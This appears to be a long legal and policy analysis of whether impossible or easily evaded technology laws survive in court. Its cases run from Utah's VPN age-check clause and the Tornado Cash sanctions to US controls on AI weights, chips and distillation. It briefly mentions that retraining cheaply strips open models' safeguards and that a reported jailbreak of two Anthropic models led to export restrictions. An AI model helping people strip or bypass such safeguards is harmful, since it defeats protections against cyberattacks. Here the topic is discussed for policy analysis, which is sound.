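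Impossibility does not by itself void a statute. California once required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp identifying marks in two places on each cartridge case. Gun makers said nobody could build such a pistol, and they cited a maxim in the state's civil code that the law never requires impossibilities. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California* (2018), the state's highest court held that the maxim helps judges interpret statutes and may sometimes excuse a person who fails to comply, but does not allow judges to strike a statute down.

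A challenger therefore needs a rule that lets courts weigh the burden of trying to comply with an impossible requirement. Challengers to state internet laws have often relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, the principle behind *Pike* balancing. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden that trade too heavily on its own.

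### New York's law and everyone else's websites

In 1996 New York made it a felony to send a minor sexual material "harmful to minors" by computer. Libraries, booksellers and online publishers sued, and in June 1997 Judge Loretta Preska of the federal trial court in Manhattan blocked the law in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*.

Preska's main concern was for people outside New York. She wrote that geography was "a virtually meaningless construct on the Internet". Someone who put a picture on a website in California could not keep New Yorkers from opening it, and an email address did not reveal where its owner lived. The only safe course was to follow New York's rule everywhere, including in states that allowed the material.

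She also counted New York's enforcement problems against the law. Protecting children was a legitimate aim, but she thought the local benefits were "not overwhelming". The law could do nothing about material posted abroad, and New York would struggle to prosecute someone in another state whose only link to New York was a website. The state also had other laws that the challengers had not attacked, including one against luring children over the internet. She weighed these modest benefits against an extreme burden on people publishing online all over the country.

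The enforceability objection mattered here, but only because the court weighed the law's small benefit against its burden on outsiders. If the same law had caught a handful of offenders without burdening outsiders, that benefit would have been enough under *Pike*.

Two parts of the ruling are weaker today. Preska also held that New York was regulating conduct wholly outside its borders, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in the 2023 pork case, when it rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Websites can also now usually tell roughly where a visitor is, as Yahoo!'s French advertisements showed as early as 2000.

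Goldsmith, who had defended national regulation of the internet in 1998, later argued with fellow law professor Eugene Volokh that location technology gives states more room to regulate online services. They reasoned that a site that can sort visitors by state can obey each state's law at a modest cost, so the *Pike* balance should often favor the state. David Post, who had predicted in 1996 that border controls would fail, replied in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that Goldsmith and Volokh greatly underestimated the burden of complying with many states' laws at once.

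### A million lawful sites

A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet providers to cut off access to child pornography within five business days after the attorney general notified them that their customers could reach it at a particular web address. The attorney general's office usually sent informal notices instead of going to a judge first.

Most providers lacked the equipment to block a single page. They mostly blocked the numerical address of the computer that held the page, or interfered with the directory that translates site names into those numbers. But hosting companies routinely put hundreds or thousands of unrelated websites on one numerical address. In blocking fewer than 400 suspect sites, providers also cut off more than 1.1 million lawful ones.

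In *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* (2004), Judge Jan DuBois of the federal trial court in Philadelphia struck down a Pennsylvania law that required internet providers to block access to child pornography. He found that users could evade the blocks through a proxy, and that a site's operator could change its numerical address while keeping the same name. He saw little evidence that the law had reduced the production of child pornography or the abuse of children, and abundant evidence that it had suppressed lawful speech, so it failed even intermediate scrutiny. He also concluded that it violated the dormant Commerce Clause. WorldCom, an internet provider, could not confine a block to Pennsylvania, so its blocks also applied to customers in other states.

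English and Austrian courts kept blocks in place despite some evasion, but those blocks targeted sites devoted mainly to piracy. Pennsylvania's blocks would have badly failed the EU rule against needlessly cutting people off from lawful material. The evidence of evasion mattered in the Philadelphia case because the blocks also cut off so much innocent material. DuBois probably would not have struck the law down if the providers had blocked only the 400 sites, even if many users had used a proxy to reach them.

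### Utah and the hidden visitor

Utah has required pornography sites to check ages since 2023. Aylo, a Cyprus company with no staff in the United States, responded by blocking adult material on its free sites for anyone whose IP address appeared to be in Utah. People in Utah could get around the block with a VPN. Senator Calvin Musselman, who sponsored the 2026 law SB 73, told KSL that this was "clearly a way around not having to age-gate".

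SB 73 dealt with VPNs in two clauses. The first, the actual-location clause, treats anyone physically in Utah as visiting from Utah, even if a VPN or some other tool makes the visit appear to come from elsewhere. The second forbids sites covered by the law from encouraging people to use a VPN to get around age checks or explaining how. The law also let a state agency enforce the age checks, with fines of $2,500 for each violation. Previously, they could be enforced only through private lawsuits.

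Aylo sued in April 2026 over the actual-location clause alone. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a legislator had asked Musselman in February how a site could find a VPN user's real location, and he replied, "I don't know the answer to that."

Ipregistry's *Utah's New VPN Law* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells data on IP addresses, explains that software can often detect a VPN because many providers publish lists of their servers and thousands of customers may share one address. But detecting a VPN shows only that the address does not belong to the visitor, and does not reveal where the visitor is.

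Residential proxies are worse because they route traffic through a device in an ordinary household. In Ipregistry's example, someone in Provo, Utah, connects through a smart TV in Henderson, Nevada, and the visit looks the same to the site as one from a Nevada resident until somebody identifies the TV as a proxy.

Websites can also get the location wrong for visitors who aren't hiding it. Ipregistry cites measurements from 2026 in which four major IP-location databases misplaced mobile phones by a median of 179 to 207 kilometres, compared with 3 to 16 for home broadband. Salt Lake City is about 180 kilometres from the Nevada border. The actual-location clause applied to anyone "actually located in the state", so it seems to have covered a phone user in Utah whose carrier made the connection appear to come from Nevada.

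Sites have some evidence of a visitor's location besides the IP address. UPR's *The owner of PornHub is suing Utah* (2026) mentions time zones and advertising data. If a visitor appeared to be in London but their browser was set to Mountain Time, the site would have reason to doubt that location. But Utah shares that time zone with several other states, and anyone can change a clock. So Aylo's claim that it had "no feasible way" to reliably identify Utahns who hide their location holds up, though it could have made better guesses than an IP address alone allows.

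### What Judge Barlow decided

Judge David Barlow issued a preliminary injunction on 24 September 2026. He agreed with Aylo that the clause "essentially imposes strict liability" on a site for knowing where its users are, meaning a site could be liable however careful it had been. The law protected sites that used an approved method of checking ages, but offered no similar protection to sites that made reasonable efforts to check location.

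A site could therefore be sure of complying only if it checked the age of every visitor everywhere, since "even one of those users" might be a Utahn whose location was hidden, according to the opinion reproduced in Slashdot's *Court Agrees with EFF* (2026). Barlow concluded that this burden on people outside Utah probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause. He also decided that the harm of enforcing a probably unconstitutional provision during the lawsuit outweighed the state's interest in enforcing it.

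Aylo's figures give an idea of the imbalance. It says its free sites have more than 200 million visitors a month, of whom about 86% appear to be outside the United States, leaving about 28 million in the country. Utah has roughly 1% of the US population. If its residents visited as often as other Americans, they would make up about 280,000 of those visitors, and Aylo would have to check some 700 people for each one in Utah. The proportion who were children hiding their location would be much smaller still. KSL's *Global porn giant sues to stop Utah's toughest-in-country protections for children* reports Aylo's claim that the checks would drive away up to 80% of customers, though the company has an interest in a high figure.

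The order applies only to the actual-location clause. Silverstein (2026) told his law firm's adult-business clients in *Federal Court Blocks Utah's "Actual-Location" Age-Verification Provision* that the rest of Utah's age-check law and the ban on encouraging people to use VPNs to avoid it are still in force.

Other accounts overstate the ruling. TechRadar's *Federal judge strikes down Utah's controversial VPN age verification rules* treats a temporary order against one clause as the end of all the VPN rules. Alajaji (2026), in *Court Agrees with EFF*, wrote that the court had blocked an attempt "to outlaw the privacy protections" of VPNs. But SB 73 did not ban VPN use, as EFF (2026) had acknowledged in the spring. At the time, EFF also suggested that a site probably had to ask for proof of age only if it learned that a VPN user was in Utah. Barlow read the clause more strictly, and that reading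 made it vulnerable.

Alajaji also writes in the headline that the law demanded "a technical impossibility". Locating every visitor was impossible, but Aylo could have obeyed the law by checking everyone's age, at great expense. Utah lost because most of that expense would have fallen on people in other states and countries. The dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states, so Aylo would need a different argument if Congress passed the same provision.

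Vagueness would be a poor ground for a challenge, since the online gambling association had lost on it when it argued that sites could not tell where their customers were. But the federal payments law punished only businesses that acted knowingly, so an honest mistake about a customer's location carried less legal risk for a gambling site than it would have for Aylo in Utah.

EFF had also argued that motivated users would evade the rules by switching to other tools within hours, and that the rules would not stop "a tech-savvy teenager". Barlow's reasoning did not depend on this, though EFF may well be right. If anything, evidence of evasion was more useful to the state, which passed the new law because people were getting around the 2023 one.

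Accounts published in the weeks after the ruling do not report an appeal. Musselman told KSL that lawmakers might have gone too far and that he would consider changing the clause in the next legislative session. The obvious fix is to require reasonable efforts, so that a site would have to age-check visitors whose location it had reason to doubt. That would reduce the burden on people outside Utah but not remove it. If 5% of Aylo's 200 million visitors used a detectable VPN, the site would have to check all 10 million, because it could not tell which of them were in Utah. A judge would find that easier to accept than checking 200 million, especially if Utah could show that many of its teenagers used VPNs, but it would still be a close question.

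### Florida's impossible feed

A 2021 Florida law restricts how large social media platforms moderate users' posts. One provision forbids them to use "post-prioritization or shadow banning algorithms" on content by or about a political candidate. The statute defines post-prioritization as placing material ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than other material.

Any ordering of a feed that includes a candidate's post breaks the law. If the feed has two posts, one of them from a candidate, the platform has to put the candidate's post first or second, and the law forbids both. According to Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt and is a firm critic of the law, Robert Hinkle, a federal trial judge in Florida, wrote in June 2026 that compliance was "literally impossible" unless a platform shut down completely.

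The limits of technology made Utah's clause impossible to obey with confidence, though better technology might help. Florida's clause is impossible to obey with any technology because the definition contradicts the duty, which makes it about the clearest example of impossibility a challenger could hope for.

Hinkle nevertheless refused to decide the case without a trial, though both the state and the two trade associations that sued, NetChoice and CCIA, had asked for judgment on the written record. One reason is that the impossible duty is one provision in a longer law. Florida also reads that provision as requiring platforms to show candidates' posts in chronological order. Hinkle observed that Florida's courts might rewrite it that way but had not yet done so. Platforms could obey that version, and the dispute would then be about whether the state may dictate the order of a feed.

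Masnick blames the Supreme Court for the trial. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), an earlier round of the same litigation, the justices held that someone who challenges an entire law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A judge has to consider every kind of platform and service the law covers, not just the best-known ones. The associations' motion dealt with six platforms. Hinkle found that the First Amendment protects how those six select and organise posts, but that finding does not settle how the law applies to the other platforms and services.

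This is a demanding rule for a provision that nobody can obey, since the duty is impossible for every platform it covers. A company might do better to challenge that one provision as applied to its own feed, though a win would protect only that company.

### Sanctions on code that nobody controls

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals. The department said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including about $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service.

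Tornado Cash runs on smart contracts, which are programs that are stored on a cryptocurrency network and carry out transactions automatically. Its developers permanently gave up the power to change the main contracts in 2020, through a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers. After that, nobody could alter those contracts, remove them or keep anyone from using them.

Six users sued, including one who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without revealing his identity to Russian hackers. They lost in a Texas trial court, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

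The case depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that ownership includes being able to exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable programs, so nobody could own them and the Treasury could not block them.

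The Treasury's regulations define property to include contracts and services, and the department argued that the programs were both. Willett rejected this too. A contract needs at least two parties, and nobody was on the other side of these programs to make an agreement. A service needs someone to perform it, and he thought the programs were better described as tools. He did not have to defer to the department's reading, because the Supreme Court had told judges earlier in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves.

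Willett also noted that North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force. This fact could help a challenger, since it means the ban bound law-abiding Americans while its main targets could carry on. But Willett used it as evidence that nobody controlled the programs, not as a separate reason to set the sanctions aside. He accepted that technology beyond anyone's control causes real harm and said Congress would have to deal with it.

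The ruling is therefore narrow. If Congress amended the statute to cover software that nobody owns, the opinion would give no reason to strike down the amendment. The ruling also covers only the programs that nobody can change. If the developers had kept the power to update them, somebody would have controlled them, and the Treasury's case would have been much stronger.

The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. Prosecutors had charged two of the service's developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or to violate sanctions.

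## Which restrictions on AI models and weights exist, and how easily are they avoided?

The Treasury could not block Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs because nobody controlled them. Published AI weights raise a similar problem, since everyone who downloads them has a complete copy. Weights that a company keeps on its own servers are much easier to control. Since 2025, American officials have tried to restrict both kinds of weights, as well as the chips that train and run models. Some of these restrictions are far easier to avoid than others.

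### Copying a model and running one

In October 2026 Reflection AI, an American startup, released an open-weight model called Beam. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it has 501 billion parameters (essentially its weights). If each takes up one byte, the file is about 500 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

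Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards by training it a little more. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

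Models also stay in circulation after their developers try to withdraw them. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had shared the weights through BitTorrent, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop copies from circulating. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 about a day after publishing it because they had skipped a safety test, and people uploaded copies they had saved. The survival of these copies does not show how many people kept using them. As with DeCSS, a takedown that leaves a file only with enthusiasts may still keep it from most people.

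Running a large model is harder than copying it, because the weights have to fit in the memory of the chips. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so Beam needs at least four of them. Few people own that much hardware, so most would rent it or use a company that hosts the model. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which only a small number of developers can afford. A government that cannot stop people from copying the weights can therefore still act against chip sellers, data centres, hosts and developers. Such measures matter less for small models, which run on a good laptop.

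### The 2025 rule and its exemption

In January 2025, shortly before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it limited exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than almost any model had used at the time.

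The rule exempted published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send a file to one customer in Brazil but not to post the same file for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since a foreign buyer could download a better model.

President Clinton refused such an exemption for encryption software in the 1990s, and Philip Karn could not get a judge to consider his argument that controlling public code was futile. In 2025, Commerce officials included much of that argument in the rule.

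The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) describes the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the episode doesn't show how easily companies would have evaded the licence requirement.

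### Ninety minutes to shut off two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another company had told officials about a way past the models' safeguards that could have let users find unknown security flaws and write working code to exploit them.

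The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it disabled the models for everyone, much as CompuServe had done with its discussion groups in 1995. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners, including American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later.

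The letter blocked access almost perfectly. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and had taken the models offline for everyone, so foreign users could not reach them through a VPN. A longer-lasting control would have been easier to avoid. If Anthropic had reopened the models to Americans only, foreigners could have borrowed American accounts. The company updated its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship and nationality, so it may have been preparing to check them.

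The letter also went further than the 2025 rule, which controlled the transfer of weights but not the use of a model over the internet. The department had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. It is for the courts to decide whether the department had the power to change its position, and a customer with staff in Canada has sued.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

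The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, K3 cost half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was not far behind it in performance. American officials could not stop the release because Moonshot and its files were in China.

American officials considered several ways of limiting the model's use at home. Sharma reports that the administration was weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Officials discussed declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial transactions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. They also considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would have required American suppliers to get a licence before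 exporting to it.

Placing a company on the Entity List does little to stop it from giving its models away. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the list when it published a model that the US standards institute, NIST, called the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy American chips, which may delay its next model, but it does not prevent Americans from downloading the models already released.

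Hosting liability would have more effect on the companies it reached. An American cloud provider is easy to find, and most businesses would rather rent a model than run it themselves. K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, big American hosts could probably no longer sign one, even without a new hosting rule. A company that had downloaded K3 and ran it on its own servers would be much harder to find.

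On 24 July, three days before Moonshot released the weights, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies published an open letter against restrictions. The list of signatories later grew to more than 230. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the text. The signatories argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

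They conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace, but they treated this as a risk of open models rather than a weakness of bans, and they did not argue that a ban would be impossible to enforce. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that most of the backers had business interests in open models.

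Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its chief executive denied wanting to shield the company's closed models from competition. He said in a statement Anthropic published that he did not consider bans on open-weight AI "a useful measure".

Part of the case against Chinese models was that their developers had copied American ones through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration was in effect separating ordinary distillation from covert copying on an industrial scale. Distillation also gets around any control on weights, because the copier never needs the file. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic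 says these measures cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. It also warned that copiers would move to less protected services if other companies did not do the same.

### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

The restrictions on foreign open-weight models that took effect covered the government's own purchases and systems, despite talk of sanctions. A defence law of December 2025 required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek,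 and agencies can ask for exceptions.

In June a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the White House did not go ahead because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the administration had listed no company for distillation. That month it sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). China's commerce ministry objected to those sanctions and to the order on federal agencies, which it called discriminatory (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

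An agency can easily delete DeepSeek's own app, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that finding DeepSeek inside another company's product is much harder. House Homeland Security Committee investigators examined three companies using Chinese models, Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, and similarly warned that anyone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

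A defence bill pending in the Senate tries to deal with this by also barring "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. Inspectors could often detect a renamed or lightly retrained copy by comparing its weights with the original's, since most of the numbers would be close. A distilled model is harder to detect because its developer trained new weights on the original's answers. The government would probably have to rely on contractors to know and disclose what their suppliers had used.

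These purchasing bans also address only some of the harms that officials fear. They may keep a biased or insecure model out of a tax office, but they do little about criminals, because criminals don't sell to the government. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committee cited, the hackers used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

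### Chips, and a rule against renting them

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still use such chips over the internet, in data centres in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China.

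On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a high risk of diversion. The department skipped the usual public comment period and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to get licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

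In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praised the Commerce rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The government used evasion to justify a wider ban, as Congress did with lottery tickets in 1895.

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and power. But the new rule depends on data centres, which must check their customers' direct and indirect ownership. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for a Chinese developer to rent through a company registered elsewhere. The rule also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained, and Chinese alternatives to American chips are improving. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware on the day it came out.

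### A proposed ban on building superintelligence

The broadest American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would apply to developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

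A ban on training would be easier to enforce than a ban on possession, because few American companies have enough chips to train a leading model, and their data centres are large and easy to spot. The obvious gap in enforcement would be foreign developers. If the list of precursor traits covers models that people already use, as the magazine's headline suggests, the law could also apply to weights on thousands of private computers, where it would be far harder to enforce.

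### How far behind are open models?

How long a control on closed models can delay access to their capabilities depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears. Sharma reports that independent measures placed Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones at the price and performance customers wanted.

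The committee also wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. It relied partly on an American developer's finding that, by September, Zhipu's latest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so this evidence better supports the conclusion that a lag of about that length is unsafe than the conclusion that the lag has disappeared.

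Comparing a model with those sold to the public, as in the comparison between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, can understate how far it trails the strongest models, because Anthropic has not made some of its models generally available.

### Do controls move users or buy time?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that American controls push users towards Chinese models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter and advertised that anyone, anywhere could download it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the models they choose, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. They also say that China narrowed the gap during three years of chip controls.

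This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Zhipu cannot have built GLM-5.2 overnight, so the letter at most gave it a good moment to advertise the model. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before June, and the low price of Chinese models would explain much of it. OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The gap might also have narrowed faster without the chip controls.

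The argument is stronger against restrictions on American open-weight models. Just Security published a version of it, warning that shutting down their development would shift the global spread of open AI towards China. The House committee's finding supports this, because American open-weight models already struggle to compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. A ban on publishing American weights would barely hinder a hacker who can download Kimi, but it would take an option away from many businesses that prefer an American model.

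The case for controls depends on acting early or against someone who can't easily move. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, which was voluntary and not an export control, shows how a delay can help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen trusted security vendors and technology companies, which could look for flaws before attackers had anything as good. The June letter interrupted this head start, because Anthropic disabled the model for them too. If defenders get several months of such access before an open model catches up, they can fix many flaws. Judge Warren hoped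 for a similar delay when he barred the hydrogen bomb article. A delay helps much less if defenders don't use it or if nobody can patch the danger.

Governments could also regulate developers before they release a model. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that developers should have to reduce the risks of the models they publish. American law could require this of American companies. Beijing decides the rules for Chinese models, and it allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (Tech Policy Press). Sharma reports that Beijing is now considering export controls on Chinese companies' most advanced weights. If it adopts them, people shut out of American models would have fewer Chinese ones to turn to, though they could keep using models they had already downloaded.

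## Can a restriction on AI weights be challenged in court, and under which test?

A company that objects to one of these American controls must first find a judge who can hear the objection. That is easy for most federal rules. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments, and it lets judges set aside arbitrary rules. Evidence of evasion is most likely to persuade a judge in a case under that Act, but Congress exempted most export controls from these provisions.

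### Congress asked officials, not judges, whether controls work

Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government's export-control functions "shall not be subject to" the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) contains a similar exemption from 1979. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, called the 1979 exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, though it wanted judges to burden foreign policy as little as possible. Congress instead put the exemption into the 2018 Act.

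Yet Congress also used the Act to require officials to consider much of the enforceability objection. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, officials who identify "emerging and foundational technologies" for control must consider how far foreign countries have developed them, how controls would affect American developers, and "the effectiveness of export controls" in limiting the spread of the technologies abroad. They must also hold a comment period.

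Elsewhere in the chapter, in the U.S. Code (2021), Congress accepted that when one country alone controls items that are widely available abroad, its controls "generally are less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items". It told the Commerce Department to set up a process to determine whether a comparable foreign product is available "in sufficient quantities to render" an American control ineffective. It also allowed officials to use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the Act's statement of policy.

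If officials refused an American developer a licence to send weights to Brazil, where people could already download an equally good Chinese model, the developer could cite every one of these passages but probably could not get a judge to apply them. The usual claim, that officials ignored something Congress told them to consider, depends on the sections that Congress made inapplicable. Officials also only have to consider effectiveness, so they can do that and still impose the control. The department can add items to its control list under a general power that does not require a comment period. Congress kept oversight of effectiveness for itself by requiring the department to report to it every year on what the controls have achieved.

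### The claims that survive

Courts can still hear constitutional claims, as they could when Philip Karn sued over his encryption disk. The 2018 Act's limit on review is also a little narrower than the provision that defeated Karn's first claim, which put the government's decision beyond "judicial review" altogether. The 2018 Act only exempts decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers under the export statute.

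Ultra vires claims, which argue that an agency exceeded its legal authority, rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency goes beyond its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition. An agency does not violate such a prohibition merely by giving too little thought to whether a restriction would be effective.

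The Act contains one prohibition that could help a publisher of weights. The department may not control anything that one section of the 1977 emergency-powers law bars the President from restricting. That section protects "informational materials", such as books, films and CD-ROMs, and federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the first restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights anyone may download are informational materials too. The government would answer that people use weights to perform tasks rather than to learn, and that the protection excludes some items that were already under export control. The argument is untested for weights but is probably the best statutory claim available, and it does not depend on whether the control would work.

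A second statutory claim is that using a model remotely does not "export" its weights, because the Act defines export mainly as the "shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States". When a user in Toronto queries a model on a server in Virginia, the user receives an answer, but the weights stay in Virginia. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted that kind of use, so it is open to this objection.

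Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, also discusses a due process claim. The paper addresses the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the Fifth Amendment also guarantees due process against the federal government. A developer with a legal interest in its model may be entitled to notice and a hearing before officials take that interest away, so Mark advises the government to define when the interest begins. At a hearing, the developer could present evidence that a control is futile, though due process would not require officials to agree. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supervised the paper, which the institute calls a starting point.

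The Act also keeps a formal hearing for companies that face civil penalties, but a company would have to export without a licence to get one, and few would risk that.

Someone also has to be willing to sue. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking who outside the leading AI companies has standing, meaning a right to bring such a case. Those companies may prefer to negotiate because they need export licences and government customers. Their users are in a weaker position. American courts have recognised a right to receive speech, but a user normally has to identify a willing speaker, and a company that has settled with the government may no longer be one.

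### Do weights express anything?

Courts would apply a demanding test to a free speech claim only if publishing weights counts as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so lawyers rely on cases about encryption and DVDs.

Rozenshtein argues that source code differs from weights because people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights only instruct machines. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code of a toy model, but even an expert cannot read the model's weights, which are just a list of numbers. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the appeal ruling in *Junger*. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech.

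The *Bernstein* appeal ruling supports Rozenshtein. It protected source code because people write it for others to read, and it expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The trial judge, however, had held that object code was protected too. *Junger* is harder to reconcile with Rozenshtein's view. The Sixth Circuit protected source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming, and that reasoning could extend to weights, which AI researchers publish partly so that others can examine and retrain them. Kerr's padlock example is a good reason to think the Sixth Circuit's wording too broad, but a trial judge in Ohio would still have to follow it.

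Rozenshtein also conceded in 2024 that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code were not speech. He thought this would seldom matter because most people used closed models or models in the cloud. It matters more now because many developers use open-weight models that other companies host, and those companies need the weights to run them.

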